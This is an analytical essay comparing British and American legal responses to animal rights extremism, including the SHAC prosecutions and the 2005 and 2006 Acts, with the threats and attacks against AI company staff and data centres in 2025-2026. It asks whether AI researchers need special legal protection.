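Prosecutors used the existing offence of blackmail, which means making an unwarranted demand with menaces. The blackmailer does not need to ask for money, because intending to cause someone else a loss is enough. SHAC demanded that companies stop dealing with HLS. Blackmail carries a maximum sentence of 14 years, almost three times that for the offences created in 2005. In January 2009 the court jailed seven activists for a total of 50 years.

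Police and prosecutors decided not to charge the activists with terrorism. A lawyer in the Crown Prosecution Service's counter-terrorism division told Mills that it was difficult to prove the ideological motive that terrorism law requires. Mills found this strange, since the movement had spent decades explaining its philosophy. Some officers who answered Mills's questionnaire gave a more practical reason, that terrorism charges would bring activists publicity and let them claim a political motive. *Not Quite Terrorism* (2013), a study of the British response, concludes that the authorities did not need terrorism laws to deal effectively with the violence.

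Police recorded 87 crimes connected with animal research in the last quarter of 2006 and 10 in the first quarter of 2010. Mills credits police operations that removed the leaders of SHAC and of the campaign to stop Oxford's laboratory, and frightened other activists. The decline had begun before the raids, so they probably sped it up rather than started it. When Mills asked specialist officers to rank police tactics, just over half put prosecution first and a third put intelligence gathering first, though they were judging their own work.

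Newton argued in *Off balance* that the success of the blackmail cases showed the 2005 offences were unnecessary and "almost certainly a mistake". This is persuasive when applied to organisers whom prosecutors could link to threats, but less so for a supplier who needs help in the first week of a campaign, because detectives took years to build the SHAC case.

### The cost to lawful protest

Newton, a lawyer, was most worried by the case involving Sequani, a testing company in Herefordshire. Seven people stood trial in 2008 for conspiring to interfere with its contracts. Over four months, the jury heard about protesters' language, a small window broken at Sequani's accountants, a guard who hurt a thumb closing a gate, and streams of faxes that blocked companies' machines for hours.

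The jury convicted only Sean Kirtley, who ran the campaign's website, and the judge sentenced him to four and a half years in prison, close to the maximum. The Court of Appeal quashed the conviction in September 2009 because the jury could only have convicted Kirtley of conspiring with people outside the group on trial, which the prosecution had never argued. The court also threw out one of the two charges that another defendant had admitted, because that charge concerned an entirely lawful protest.

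Newton objected that the Act turns minor offences into serious crimes only when the protest is about animal research. An animal rights protester can therefore face prison for conduct that would lead only to a caution in another campaign. Newton slightly overstates the Act's reach by suggesting that a simple trespass is enough, since the Act covers a tort only if it causes loss or damage. But an office occupation that stopped work for an afternoon would probably meet that requirement.

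Injunctions also restricted people who had nothing to do with extremism. Peter Harbour, a 69-year-old retired physicist with no criminal record, campaigned to stop a power company from filling Thrupp Lake in Oxfordshire with ash. The company obtained an injunction under the 1997 Act, and NETCU posted it alongside the one protecting HLS on its website, which existed to help businesses deal with extremists. Harbour asked the head of the unit to remove the name, but the head refused.

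The national police units soon took an interest in other movements. The unit that held the intelligence on animal rights groups also placed an undercover officer, Mark Kennedy, among environmental activists who planned to occupy a power station. Police arrested 114 people the evening before the planned occupation, and the trial collapsed in 2011 because the defence had not seen evidence it should have been shown. Official inspectors later found that the unit had not controlled the operation adequately. Police also used terrorism powers at airports to question animal rights activists whom they would not have charged with terrorism. Lynn Sawyer, stopped at Birmingham in 2009 on the way back from a meeting in Oslo, said officers had asked about family, friends and religious beliefs.

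The ABPI argued that lawful protest had not suffered, because the number of people at peaceful demonstrations did not fall in 2006. In 2005, however, there were more demonstrations but fewer people at them, according to the Research Defence Society's article. Police records show that the total number of animal rights incidents, most of them lawful, fell steadily from 2006 to 2010. Mills thinks that people became afraid to protest under an animal rights banner. Some may instead have lost interest after SHAC's leaders went to prison. Still, the decline undermines the ABPI's argument, which relied on a single year.

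### Could ministers extend these laws to other fields?

Section 149 lets a minister extend the two 2005 offences to protect other kinds of people or organisations by order, without a new Act of Parliament. The minister must first be satisfied that there has been a series of acts against them that would have been offences had the targets been animal research organisations. The section was unchanged as of 2024.

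AI labs could therefore qualify in principle, but only after attacks had happened. Threats made in San Francisco would probably not count, because they would not have been offences under the Act even if they had targeted an animal laboratory. Extending the Act to AI labs would also repeat the problem Newton identified, by punishing one group of protesters more heavily than others for the same behaviour. Ministers do not appear to have used the power so far.

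When protests at laboratories and animal breeders increased again, the government chose a different law, section 7 of the *Public Order Act 2023*. It makes it an offence to deliberately or recklessly interfere with the use or operation of "key national infrastructure", such as railways, airports and power stations. Anyone charged can argue they had a reasonable excuse. On 12 February 2026, regulations added the life sciences to the list.

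Mills & Reeve's *Public Order Act 2023* (2026) explains that the change covers infrastructure used mainly for pharmaceutical research, development or manufacturing, and anything used for licensed work on animals. Mills & Reeve, a law firm that advises targeted organisations, welcomed the change because its clients had found injunctions of limited use against disruptive protest. Confidence in injunctions was notably higher in 2005, but the problem has also changed. Recent campaigns have relied heavily on obstruction, such as the long-running protest camp outside MBR Acres, which breeds beagles for laboratories.

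Sarah Jones, the policing minister, told a Commons committee in December 2025 that protests were threatening Britain's ability to make vaccines and that the industry could not always operate. Hansard's *Draft Public Order Act 2023* (2025) shows that MPs from several parties were unconvinced, pointing out that the police already had powers against harassment, criminal damage, trespass and blocking roads. Roger Gale, a Conservative who supported the 2023 Act, said that it should not cover animal research. The Conservative spokesman asked why the police considered the 2005 Act insufficient and which protests they would have handled differently. Jones replied that the interference offence had not previously applied to these sites, which is true but does not explain why the older offences had failed. Officials estimated that there would be about 40 charges but described that number as highly unpredictable.

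The new offence does not require intimidation or an intention to harm anyone. It can therefore apply to a protester who blocks a beagle breeder's gate, but it adds little protection for a scientist who is threatened at home. According to Bates Wells, a law firm acting for opponents of the regulations, police have used it to arrest two protesters outside MBR Acres. The maximum penalty is a year in prison.

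Opponents have brought two legal challenges. Animal Aid argues that Parliament meant the list to cover only infrastructure essential to national life, and that the government talked to industry but not to the animal groups whose protests it was restricting, according to Landmark Chambers' *High Court Grants Permission for Judicial Review Challenge to Public Order Regulations*. Lawyers for Animals and Sole Iriart, a campaigner at the camp outside MBR Acres, also call the decision irrational. The High Court has allowed both cases to proceed but appears not to have ruled on either by early December 2026.

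## What did American law add, and where did free speech limit it?

Congress made it a federal crime to sabotage animal laboratories in 1992, thirteen years before Parliament created its own special offences. This first law, the Animal Enterprise Protection Act, mainly protected property. By 2002 it applied to people who used the mail, the internet or another interstate facility to cause "physical disruption" to an animal enterprise and intentionally damaged or destroyed property the enterprise used. It did not cover damage to the home of a laboratory's insurance broker, so it was poorly suited to SHAC's secondary targeting.

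Congress rewrote the law in November 2006 as the *Animal Enterprise Terrorism Act* (2006). Prosecutors must still show that the accused used an interstate facility and meant to damage or interfere with an animal enterprise. They must also prove that the accused intentionally either damaged property belonging to the enterprise or anyone connected with it, or put someone in reasonable fear that they or a close relative would be killed or seriously injured. The fear must come from at least two acts, such as threats, trespass, vandalism or harassment. The law also covers attempts and conspiracies.

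"Animal enterprise" includes universities and companies that use animals for research, as well as farms, food producers, zoos, pet shops, furriers, circuses and rodeos. The maximum sentence depends on the harm.

| What the offence caused | Maximum prison term |
|---|---|
| Damage of $10,000 or less, with no fear of serious injury | 1 year |
| Damage of more than $10,000, or reasonable fear of death or serious injury | 5 years |
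| Damage of more than $100,000, or substantial injury | 10 years |
| Damage of more than $1 million, or serious injury | 20 years |
| Someone's death | Life |

Courts can also make offenders pay for repeating ruined experiments. The Act exempts peaceful picketing and any other expression that the First Amendment, the free speech guarantee in the US Constitution, protects.

### SHAC's American organisers in court

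In March 2006 a jury convicted SHAC's American organisation and six of its activists of conspiring to violate the 1992 Act, and some of them of stalking and telephone harassment. The judge sentenced the six activists to between one and six years in prison. The federal appeals court for the Third Circuit upheld the convictions in *United States v. Fullmer* (2009).

The organisers had run a website that published the home addresses of people linked to HLS. An insurance executive in Dallas found her children's names there, along with their school, the family's church and their car's number plate. Someone e-mailed her to ask how she would feel if they cut open her son and filled him with poison. Her seven-year-old twice picked up a kitchen knife to defend the family. The protests stopped after her employer, the insurance broker Marsh, dropped HLS.

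The defendants argued that the website was political speech and that anonymous strangers had committed the crimes. The court agreed that much of the website was lawful. Under a 1969 Supreme Court decision, the government can punish someone for encouraging crime only if the words are meant to cause immediate lawbreaking and are likely to do so. The court therefore treated reports of past vandalism as protected speech, along with the organising of demonstrations outside homes within the limits of an injunction. It even protected a list of "Top 20 Terror Tactics", which SHAC had copied from a group that defended animal research, because nothing suggested that anyone was about to use them.

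But SHAC had also sent supporters the software and the start time for attacks meant to overload companies' computers. The judges treated this as incitement to an immediate crime. Such attacks had crashed HLS's systems twice and cost the company $400,000 in lost business. The judges also found "true threats", which the First Amendment does not protect. SHAC's protesters had carried photographs of the injured Brian Cass, and an organiser, Lauren Gazzola, had threatened to burn down a Boston broker's house during a protest outside it. A Massachusetts court had earlier dismissed charges over that protest on free speech grounds, but it had considered only what happened outside the house, while the federal jury also heard about the website and the other protests.

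The case against Joshua Harper, who organised SHAC's campaign in Seattle, is more troubling. The court accepted that Harper's own conduct was not illegal and that punishing him for his speeches alone would be unconstitutional. It still upheld his conviction, because the jury could treat his speeches and phone calls as evidence that he had joined the conspiracy. An activist who praises lawbreaking and stays in touch with people who organise it therefore takes a legal risk.

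One of the three judges, Michael Fisher, would have overturned all the convictions under the 1992 Act. Most of the evidence concerned Marsh, banks and other companies that were not animal enterprises, and Fisher thought the prosecution had not proved a plan to disrupt HLS physically. But he accepted that the evidence was enough for the stalking and telephone charges, so all three judges agreed that laws protecting everyone covered the worst of the harassment.

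The decision does not make publishing someone's address a crime in itself. The judges called the posting of personal details "more problematic" than the rest of the website, but they relied on the beatings, vandalism and threats to decide what the postings meant. Without such a history, someone who published a list of addresses would have a better defence.

### Protests at researchers' homes

The first major test of the 2006 Act on home protests went badly for prosecutors, although they defeated a challenge to the Act itself. In March 2009 a grand jury indicted four activists over demonstrations at the homes of researchers from the University of California's Berkeley and Santa Cruz campuses. The defendants argued that the Act was too broad and too vague. Judge Ronald Whyte rejected both arguments in an October 2009 order, reprinted by Georgetown Law (2009). He noted that the defendants had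 not given a single example of protected speech that would also meet the Act's requirement of intentionally causing fear of death or serious injury.

Nine months later, Judge Whyte of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed the charges in *United States v. Buddenberg* (2010) because the indictment mostly repeated the wording of the Act. One count named no victim, place or threat, and covered ten months and fifteen counties. Prosecutors had separately listed eight incidents and handed over more than 3,000 pages of documents, but Whyte ruled that these could not repair the indictment, because nobody could tell which facts the grand jury had considered. He thought precision was especially important when the conduct might fall anywhere between crime and protected protest.

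The decision left the Act in force, and prosecutors could have brought a more detailed indictment, but they appear not to have done so. The Center for Constitutional Rights, a legal advocacy group that represented the defendants, said the charges had covered only lawful acts such as chanting, leafleting and looking up researchers online. But the indictment also alleged criminal trespass and threats, though it did not say what the threats were. Prosecutors have had more success using the Act against people who committed arson or released mink from fur farms, where the facts are easier to describe.

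California passed its own law, the Researcher Protection Act, in 2008. The act made it a misdemeanour to enter an academic researcher's residential property to interfere with their academic freedom. It also made it a crime to publish information about researchers or their families with the intent that someone else imminently use it to commit a violent crime, if such a crime was likely to follow. This wording closely follows the Supreme Court's test for incitement, so it should survive a free speech challenge, but it is also hard to use against someone who posts an address that others act on months later. The law is not limited to animal research, but it covers only people at colleges and universities.

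In 2008 the university also obtained a civil court order in Los Angeles requiring named activists and groups to keep their distance from the homes of UCLA researchers. American courts can impose limits like these more easily around a house than in a public square. In 1988 the Supreme Court let a Wisconsin town ban picketing aimed at a single home, partly because people inside cannot escape it. But an order against named people does little to stop an unidentified person who comes to the house at night.

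### Does the 2006 Act criminalise ordinary campaigning?

Five activists, including Gazzola, sued in December 2011 to have the 2006 Act struck down. They said they had avoided lawful protest because they feared prosecution. In *Blum v. Holder* (2014), the First Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that their fear was too speculative to give them the right to sue, since nobody had prosecuted them under the Act or threatened to. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case that November, according to the Center for Constitutional Rights' *Blum v. Holder*.

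The main objection concerns the ban on causing "the loss" of property. The Center for Constitutional Rights' *Update on CCR's Animal Enterprise Terrorism Case* argues that property includes profits, which would make the Act a threat to almost any effective animal rights campaign. The Act excludes losses from a lawful boycott from "economic damage", but that term affects sentences and compensation, not the definition of the crime. Campaigners therefore have to rely on the general exemption for protected expression. This should be enough for leaflets and pickets, but it is less help for a peaceful sit-in, which the First Amendment doesn't protect.

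The courts in *Blum* and *Buddenberg* did not settle this objection. Whyte ruled that the four defendants could not challenge the property clause because prosecutors had not charged them under it. In 2017 the federal appeals court in Chicago considered the clause in a case about a raid on an Illinois fur farm and upheld the Act.

The New York City Bar Association's *Amicus Brief* (2013), which supported the five activists, argued that the label "terrorism" would discourage people from speaking even if no court ever convicted them. A supporter of the Act can reply that its title adds nothing to what prosecutors must prove, but the title may still deter people from joining a picket, since they are unlikely to read the definitions. We don't know how many people have stayed away, for much the same reason that we don't know how many students avoided animal research.

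### The University of Washington's committee

American research institutions that use animals generally need a committee to review their experiments. PETA and a regional animal rights group used Washington State's public records law to request documents identifying the members of the University of Washington's committee. Members sued to keep their names secret, saying disclosure would put them at risk of harassment.

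The members first persuaded a federal judge that releasing the records might violate their freedom of association. The appeals court reversed that decision in February 2023, according to the law firm Duane Morris' summary, *PETA Open Records Case Takes an Interesting Turn* (2023). The members then won a second order by claiming a constitutional right to privacy. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press and 12 media organisations supported PETA's appeal, and in December 2024 the appeals court ruled that the privacy argument was also unlikely to succeed.

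In the latest ruling, on 10 April 2025, the trial judge in *Poe v. University of Washington* (2025) refused a further request because the members had not shown that disclosure was likely to cause them substantial and irreparable harm. A month later the members asked the court to dismiss their case, according to LegalReader's *Victory for Public Disclosure!* (2025). PETA's Waldman (2025) reported in *Victory! University of Washington Animal Oversight Committee to Reveal Members' Full Names* that the state attorney general's office said that August that full names would appear in appointment letters, streamed meetings and minutes.

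PETA had a reasonable case for disclosure, because the committee makes decisions for a public university and outsiders cannot check for conflicts of interest without names. The members also had reason to worry, given what had happened to researchers elsewhere. But they sought protection before any of them had been attacked, and after the violence of the 2000s had largely ended. Under the rulings, a state legislature can still protect names, much as Oregon's protected some personal details of university staff. Public records laws apply to AI researchers at state universities but generally not to private AI labs.

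### Did these laws reduce the attacks?

In *An Overview of Bombing and Arson Attacks* (2013), Chermak, Freilich and colleagues at START, a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland, counted 239 bombings and arsons in the United States between 1995 and 2010. Their figures combine the ALF with the Earth Liberation Front, an environmental network with overlapping membership. Attacks rose from nine in 2002 to a peak of 28 in 2003, then fell slowly for two years and sharply in 2006.

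Congress's new Act became law on 27 November 2006, too late to explain a fall in attacks that year. In its review of attacks up to January 2021, CSIS judged that the threat was at a historical low and gave the Act part of the credit, but its figures show a sharp decline by 2004, before the Act passed. The Act may have helped keep the numbers low afterwards, although START's count rose somewhat in 2007 and 2008 and again in 2010.

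Arrests are a more plausible cause, because a few people committed many of the attacks. START linked 59 convicted offenders to 147 offences, and seven of them accounted for 65 of those offences. Police made an arrest in only about a third of the attacks, but catching one prolific offender could matter a great deal. From late 2005 the FBI arrested members of a cell responsible for about 20 of the arsons. The cell had stopped its attacks in 2001, so the arrests can't have worked simply by removing active arsonists. CSIS suggests that pressure from the FBI made activists more willing to inform on one another, which could have deterred cells that were still active.

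Most of the punishment seems to have come from general criminal law. The offenders in START's data received an average of 86 months in prison, far more than the three years the 1992 Act allowed for property damage. Federal prosecutors handled 89% of the cases, and nearly all the defendants pleaded guilty.

Few of the offenders had visible links to lawful campaigning. Chermak and colleagues found that only 6% had taken part in movement protests and 2% had handed out leaflets. They relied on public sources, so they probably missed some offenders who had done so, but the figures suggest that watching demonstrators would have been a poor way to find arsonists.

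This evidence doesn't show how well the law protected researchers from harassment. START counted only bombings and arsons, and 28% of the ALF's attacks, about 30 in 16 years, hit universities or research facilities. Most of the rest hit businesses such as meat plants, fur companies and restaurants. Neither set of figures would include threatening phone calls to a scientist, even if they came every night.

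### What protects people who work on AI?

An AI lab is not an animal enterprise, so the 2006 Act does not cover its staff, and prosecutors have to use general laws. Federal law makes it a crime to send threats across state lines by mail, telephone or e-mail, and the stalking law used to win the convictions in the SHAC case applies regardless of the victim's job. Since a Supreme Court ruling in 2023, prosecutors in threat cases must show that the speaker at least recklessly ignored the risk that others would find the words threatening.

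For the most serious attacks, these laws carry heavier penalties than the animal statute. The Justice Department's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026) announced explosives and firearms charges against the man accused of attacking Sam Altman's home. The explosives charge carries five to 20 years in prison. Under the 2006 Act, a firebomb that injured nobody and did less than $100,000 of damage would carry at most five years. The US attorney said the case might also be treated as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed an attempt to change public policy. The United States has no general crime of domestic terrorism, so that label would mainly affect the sentence.

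State law fills some of the gaps. California makes it a crime to post someone's personal details electronically to frighten them and provoke imminent harassment by others, and it lets employers seek restraining orders for threatened employees. But the state's Researcher Protection Act covers only academic researchers, so it protects a Berkeley professor who studies AI safety but not a former student doing the same work at OpenAI.

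### Should AI workers have a law of their own?

Supporters of a special law could point to secondary targeting, such as a smashed window at a supplier's office or paint on an investor's car. Federal laws already cover firebombs and serious threats, but local police usually deal with these smaller crimes and may not notice that the same campaign is committing them in several states. A law modelled on the 2006 Act would let the FBI treat the incidents as one case from the start. The danger to investors is plausible, since the document that police found on the suspect in the Altman case listed the names and addresses of investors as well as chief executives. The British experience also suggests that suppliers may hold out longer if they expect the police to take them seriously.

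However, stalking law was enough to convict SHAC's leading organisers, and attacks in the United States fell before Congress passed the broader Act. A special law for AI would also be hard to draft. The animal statute covers businesses that "use or sell" animals or animal products, and an AI equivalent would cover almost every large US company. A law that protected only the staff of a few leading labs would leave out university researchers, as well as whistleblowers and campaigners who received the same threats for criticising those labs. AI companies are also involved in the political debate over how to regulate them, so protesters would have reason to see such a law as taking sides. British ministers can extend the 2005 offences by order, but the US government would need Congress to pass a new Act, which at least guarantees a public debate.

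The case against a special law looks stronger for now. California could easily extend its 2008 Act to researchers outside universities, although few offenders would meet its strict test. Congress could also strengthen the laws on stalking and doxxing for everyone, regardless of their work or which side they are on. A special law would be easier to justify if campaigns began driving away AI labs' suppliers through repeated crimes that local police could not link to one another.

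## What threats do AI researchers face, and how far does the comparison hold?

No campaign like those against animal research appears to have formed against an AI lab so far. Since late 2025, people at AI companies have faced the firebombing of a chief executive's home, a few lesser incidents and a growing number of threats, which only security firms seem to have counted. Ordinary employees have also received threats, but it is unclear from published accounts how many were researchers, let alone safety researchers.

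OpenAI went into lockdown on 21 November 2025 after a warning, and no attack was reported afterwards. SHAC's leaders denied any part in violence but kept choosing targets for their supporters. Stop AI, by contrast, expelled the man and reported him to the police.

### The firebomb at Sam Altman's home

At about 4 a.m. on 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail over the fence of Altman's house in San Francisco and set an outside gate on fire. Global News (2026) reported that no one was injured. Less than an hour later, according to prosecutors, 20-year-old Daniel Moreno-Gama of Texas tried to break the glass doors of OpenAI's headquarters with a chair and said he had come to burn the place down and kill anyone inside.

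The Justice Department alleges that Moreno-Gama travelled to San Francisco to kill Altman. Police found him with a jug of kerosene, a lighter and a document titled "Your Last Warning". In it, prosecutors say, he admitted trying to kill Altman, argued for killing other AI chief executives and their investors, and asked readers to join him. He allegedly e-mailed a version to his former college the same day. According to court documents quoted by the Associated Press, he wrote of "our impending extinction" (Lozano and Oyekanmi, 2026).

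In *A Silent Escalation*, Lubrano (2026) wrote that Moreno-Gama had reportedly suggested, in a podcast interview some months earlier, "Luigi'ing" chief executives. The word refers to Luigi Mangione, who is accused of murdering the head of the insurer UnitedHealthcare in 2024. Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, worries that the attack on Altman could inspire imitators in the same way. Some people online praised the attack, and one commenter suggested it should happen every night.

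San Francisco's district attorney charged Moreno-Gama with attempted arson and the attempted murder of Altman and a security guard. AP (2026) reported that he pleaded not guilty in May. He also faces the federal explosives and firearms charges. His public defender, Diamond Ward, called the case "a property crime at best", according to Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026).

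The defence says Moreno-Gama was in acute psychosis at the time. According to Courthouse News, Ward said Moreno-Gama had started seeing a psychiatrist in February, and a prosecutor complained that the defence had blacked out most of a doctor's report. At a hearing on 8 July, the court heard that his diagnosis could qualify him for diversion, which lets some defendants receive treatment instead of ordinary prosecution, but his lawyers were not asking for it. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) gave 19 August as the date of the preliminary hearing, at which a judge decides whether the evidence justifies a trial. There are no reports of a verdict in either case.

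Illness and ideology could both have played a part. A psychotic person can still choose a target because of what he has read, and the writings in the complaint describe in detail who should die and why. But if the defence is right, we can infer less from the case about where the anti-AI movement is heading than the headlines suggested. The animal rights cells, by contrast, were groups that planned together for years.

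Within three days of the firebombing, police arrested two more people on suspicion of negligent discharge of a weapon after a gunshot at the same house. That offense does not require intent to hit anyone. Without evidence of a motive, the gunshot shouldn't count as an attack on AI.

### Threats to other people at AI companies

On 15 April a man got into Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters and handed over an envelope addressed to one of the company's executives. He said he wanted to warn that the executive was at risk of being killed. The visit ended without force or an arrest. *Le minacce contro le aziende di AI sono in aumento* (2026), an article in the Italian publication Il Post that draws on *Wall Street Journal* reporting, treats the visit as intimidation. It may have been, or the man may have been frightened and trying to help, and staff at the front desk had no way to know which.

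San Francisco police also answered several calls in the months before July about threats to employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. People had applied for jobs at these companies, in some cases perhaps under false names, and then posted hateful messages and threatened executives and staff. Animal rights campaigners also applied for jobs, but mostly to get inside laboratories and film them, and the public sometimes benefited from what they found.

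Il Post also reports that threats against AI executives and their data centres rose sevenfold between late February and May 2026, according to Liferaft, a company that monitors the internet for threats to its corporate clients. The rise was faster than Liferaft had expected from earlier trends.

Liferaft sells such monitoring, so it has a commercial interest in companies being worried. Il Post gives no starting number, and a rise from ten threats to seventy would mean something very different from a rise from a thousand to seven thousand. The period includes the attack on Altman, which probably prompted many angry posts from people who would never act on them. I still expect part of the increase to be real, given the police calls, but the figure is almost no help in judging how much danger any one employee is in.

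Lubrano notes that nobody has built a comprehensive global database of anti-technology attacks, and that existing databases often misfile them. They often list even Ted Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", as an environmentalist, although his targets included computer scientists. His bombs killed three people between 1978 and 1995. Any total also depends heavily on what counts as an anti-technology attack. Lubrano's recent examples include anarchists who allegedly cut the power to arms factories near Bourges in France, and a group that burned power cables in Berlin. Neither attack seems to have had much to do with AI.

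There is least evidence about threats to researchers below executive rank. Lubrano writes that researchers have faced threats from anti-technology extremists but attract less attention because they are less prominent. Nobody appears to have counted threats to AI researchers separately, or abuse of safety researchers by people who support AI and think safety work is holding it back. Animal research had the same gap until the *Nature* polls, decades after the first attacks, showed how many working scientists had been affected.

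### Data centres and the officials who approve them

Four days before the attack on Altman, someone fired 13 bullets at the home of Ron Gibson, a city-county councillor in Indianapolis who had backed a $500 million data centre. The Counter Extremism Project's *Anti-Tech Extremism and the Data Center Challenge* records that investigators reportedly found a note reading "No Data Centers".

In November, the Soufan Center (2025), a research group that studies political violence, described threats to sabotage data centres. By the following May, it reported in *Violent Threats and Data Center Resistance Accelerate* (2026) that the most extreme online rhetoric had led to individuals being targeted, and that some of the most threatening language appeared around local decisions on new sites. Clara Broekaert, an analyst at the centre, said threats increasingly named the officials who approve projects,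 according to the Miami Herald.

Cambridge's proposed primate centre is a precedent for pressure on planning decisions, though nobody shot at the councillors who refused it permission. Councillors who have read about Gibson have a more personal reason to vote against a project, and they may never disclose it.

Companies have responded by buying protection. Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats* quotes an executive at Salute, which provides services to data centre operators, describing "an incredible uptick" in enquiries about security. Salute sells those services, so the quote is better evidence of worry among operators than of attacks.

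Most opposition to data centres is about electricity bills, water use and noise rather than the dangers of advanced AI, and residents often win by lawful means. By one estimate, opposition blocked or delayed $98 billion worth of American projects between March and June 2025. People who can stop a project at a council meeting have less reason to turn to crime, although that did not protect Gibson.

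### Could attackers turn from executives to researchers?

The Counter Extremism Project, which campaigns against extremist groups, summarises an April 2026 analysis in *CTC Sentinel*, a journal of the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point. Its author argues that AI is changing the economic, institutional and social conditions that give rise to political violence, and part of the argument concerns target substitution.

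Chief executives of AI labs are the most attractive targets because they are famous, but they can also afford the best protection. As their security improves, the argument goes, the risk may shift to researchers, who visibly help build the technology and often work on open university campuses. Similarly, attackers who cannot get into a company's offices may attack the power supply, and those who cannot reach a national figure may target a local politician who approved a data centre.

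Nearly 40% of the main American technology companies reported spending on executive security in 2025, up from about 27% four years earlier, according to Il Post. The animal research case gives some support to the idea that protecting some people shifts attacks to others, since British attackers seem to have moved on to other companies' staff once injunctions protected their first targets.

There is no sign of the same shift in AI yet. Moreno-Gama allegedly went to the home of the industry's best-known executive, where a guard was on duty, and then to a headquarters with its own security staff. The people on his list were executives and investors. The Miami Herald reported that the West Point study "found" grievances shifting from executives to local officials, but the study is a theoretical framework, and its author says it does not test its ideas against a dataset.

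Substitution also requires an attacker who is still free to choose another target. SHAC could redirect its supporters because it had an office, a mailing list and years to work in. A lone attacker whom police arrest within hours does not go on to another target. Substitution would then require someone else to read the coverage, notice the guards and choose a person without any.

If that happened, safety researchers at universities and small charities could be more exposed than colleagues doing the same work in a lab. Although they have the least to do with the race that attackers object to, their workplaces are open to the public and few of their employers have a security department. Audie Leventhal, the Utah neuroscientist, gave up teaching for much the same reason.

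### Fear of extinction as a motive

Most of the grievances in the West Point analysis concern harm that people think AI has already done, such as a lost job or a wrongful decision by an algorithm. Fear of extinction concerns future harm, so somebody who acts on it must believe a forecast and also believe that governments will not act in time. According to the analysis, such a person may choose targets for practical effect, such as staff, suppliers or infrastructure whose loss would delay the technology. A little-known engineer could therefore matter more as a target than a famous chief executive.

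Intimidating AI researchers is a weak strategy even from the attacker's own point of view. Activists who closed a cat-breeding farm achieved something they wanted, because no more cats would be bred there. Frightening one researcher out of one lab barely slows a field in which many companies and countries compete. PauseAI and Stop AI want rules that bind everyone, and violence makes governments less likely to listen to people asking for such rules.

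The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that after the attack, San Francisco's district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, urged the country to reflect on the "often incendiary rhetoric" about AI. But some of the starkest warnings come from inside the labs. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that the researcher Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic in September 2026 and accused the leading labs of "gambling with our lives". Anthropic's current head of alignment science publicly agreed that AI could kill humanity. Hall reported in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* that security experts wanted tighter oversight, not panic.

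The West Point author makes a stronger version of Jenkins's point, arguing that safety researchers already describe the danger, say who is responsible and admit that regulation has fallen short, so a violent reader has to add only the belief that lawful means are hopeless. That belief seems to be the most important step toward violence, though, because very large numbers of people have heard these warnings and the author counts fewer than a handful of alleged attackers motivated by any grievance about AI.

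Asking researchers to stop describing a risk they believe in would also have a chilling effect, and it would be odd to protect safety researchers by discouraging their main work. A narrower request is easier to defend, namely that people describe the danger as they see it without suggesting that particular individuals deserve to be hurt or that politics has already failed.

According to the same analysis, a disillusioned researcher might turn to sabotage, though there is no documented case. The usual alternative for researchers who lose faith in a lab is to resign, as Coxon did, and they can get a hearing in the national press when they do.

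### Lawful critics are not a security threat

Lubrano's main policy advice is to distinguish lawful critics from extremists. People who worry about jobs, the environment, loss of control or extinction have legitimate concerns, and most opposition to data centres has been peaceful. Lubrano argues that treating these critics as a security problem would deny a say to people affected by technology and help the most radical groups, who already claim that nobody listens.

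By June, American agencies had begun tracking what they call "anti-tech extremism". SOFX's *FBI, DHS Track 'Anti-Tech Extremism' as AI Backlash Grows* (2026) summarises internal documents that WIRED obtained. Analysts in Northern Virginia reported that anti-government extremists had done some planning to target data centres, which is a normal matter for police. But a New York report warned that the spread of AI might fuel "large-scale protests that devolve into civil unrest", which groups people who march with people who attack. The FBI told WIRED that it investigates people who commit or intend to commit violence and other crimes. An NBC survey found that 46% of registered voters had a negative view of AI, so disapproval is far too common to be a useful warning sign.

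Companies may also be tempted to treat activism as a threat. In September, Krištopaitytė (2026) reported in *Anthropic is developing a surveillance system to track anti-AI activists* that the company had listed activism as a "global threat". An AI lab has good reason to look for threats against its staff, especially after the spring of 2026. Monitoring people because they organise marches would be much harder to justify, and some of those people agree with the lab's own safety researchers.

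British experience supports part of Lubrano's warning, because the police units that dealt with animal rights extremism went on to watch or name peaceful campaigners in other movements. It is less clear that this caused violence. Attacks in Britain fell while lawful protesters were complaining about injunctions, although some activists recalled becoming more militant after SHAC's founders went to prison. The main reasons to leave lawful critics alone are their rights and the waste of police time, and the risk of radicalising them is a plausible further reason.

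### Where the two cases are alike

In both cases, attackers targeted named individuals as representatives of a whole system. Some of these people, including investors, had only a financial connection to it.

Both causes also involve very high moral stakes. Someone who thinks that laboratories torture millions of animals, or that a few companies may end human life, can come to think that ordinary rules matter less. Nearly everyone who holds these beliefs still obeys the law, but the beliefs make violence easier to justify, which is why the reaction of other people in the movement matters so much.

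AI labs also depend on investors, builders, power companies and data centres, much as HLS depended on a bank and a stockbroker. The West Point author thinks that SHAC's method of secondary targeting could transfer directly to cloud companies, cooling contractors and construction firms. A small contractor could probably drop an AI customer as easily as HLS's cleaners dropped HLS. But the people now fighting data centres mostly want to keep a particular building out of their town, and they have no obvious interest in pursuing a lab's suppliers across the country.

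### Where the comparison breaks down

The largest difference is that no known anti-AI group supplies hidden cells with targets, as SHAC's public campaign did. This should mean far fewer attacks, and reported home visits to AI researchers come nowhere near the number in Britain at their peak.

Even if AI researchers face fewer attacks, those attacks may be no less dangerous. An attacker acting alone has no comrades to object and no campaign to protect, both of which restrained SHAC's activists. CSIS counted no deaths from American animal rights extremism, while Kaczynski killed three people by himself. Moreno-Gama allegedly meant to kill from the start. Employers who prepare only for SHAC's kind of harassment could be unprepared for a lone attacker.

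Money also makes AI labs much harder to close. HLS nearly failed over one bank loan, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic can spend millions on protecting executives alone, and their largest suppliers have far more to lose by leaving than HLS's did. But this wealth protects the companies better than their staff, because a junior researcher's home is safer only if the employer pays to protect it.

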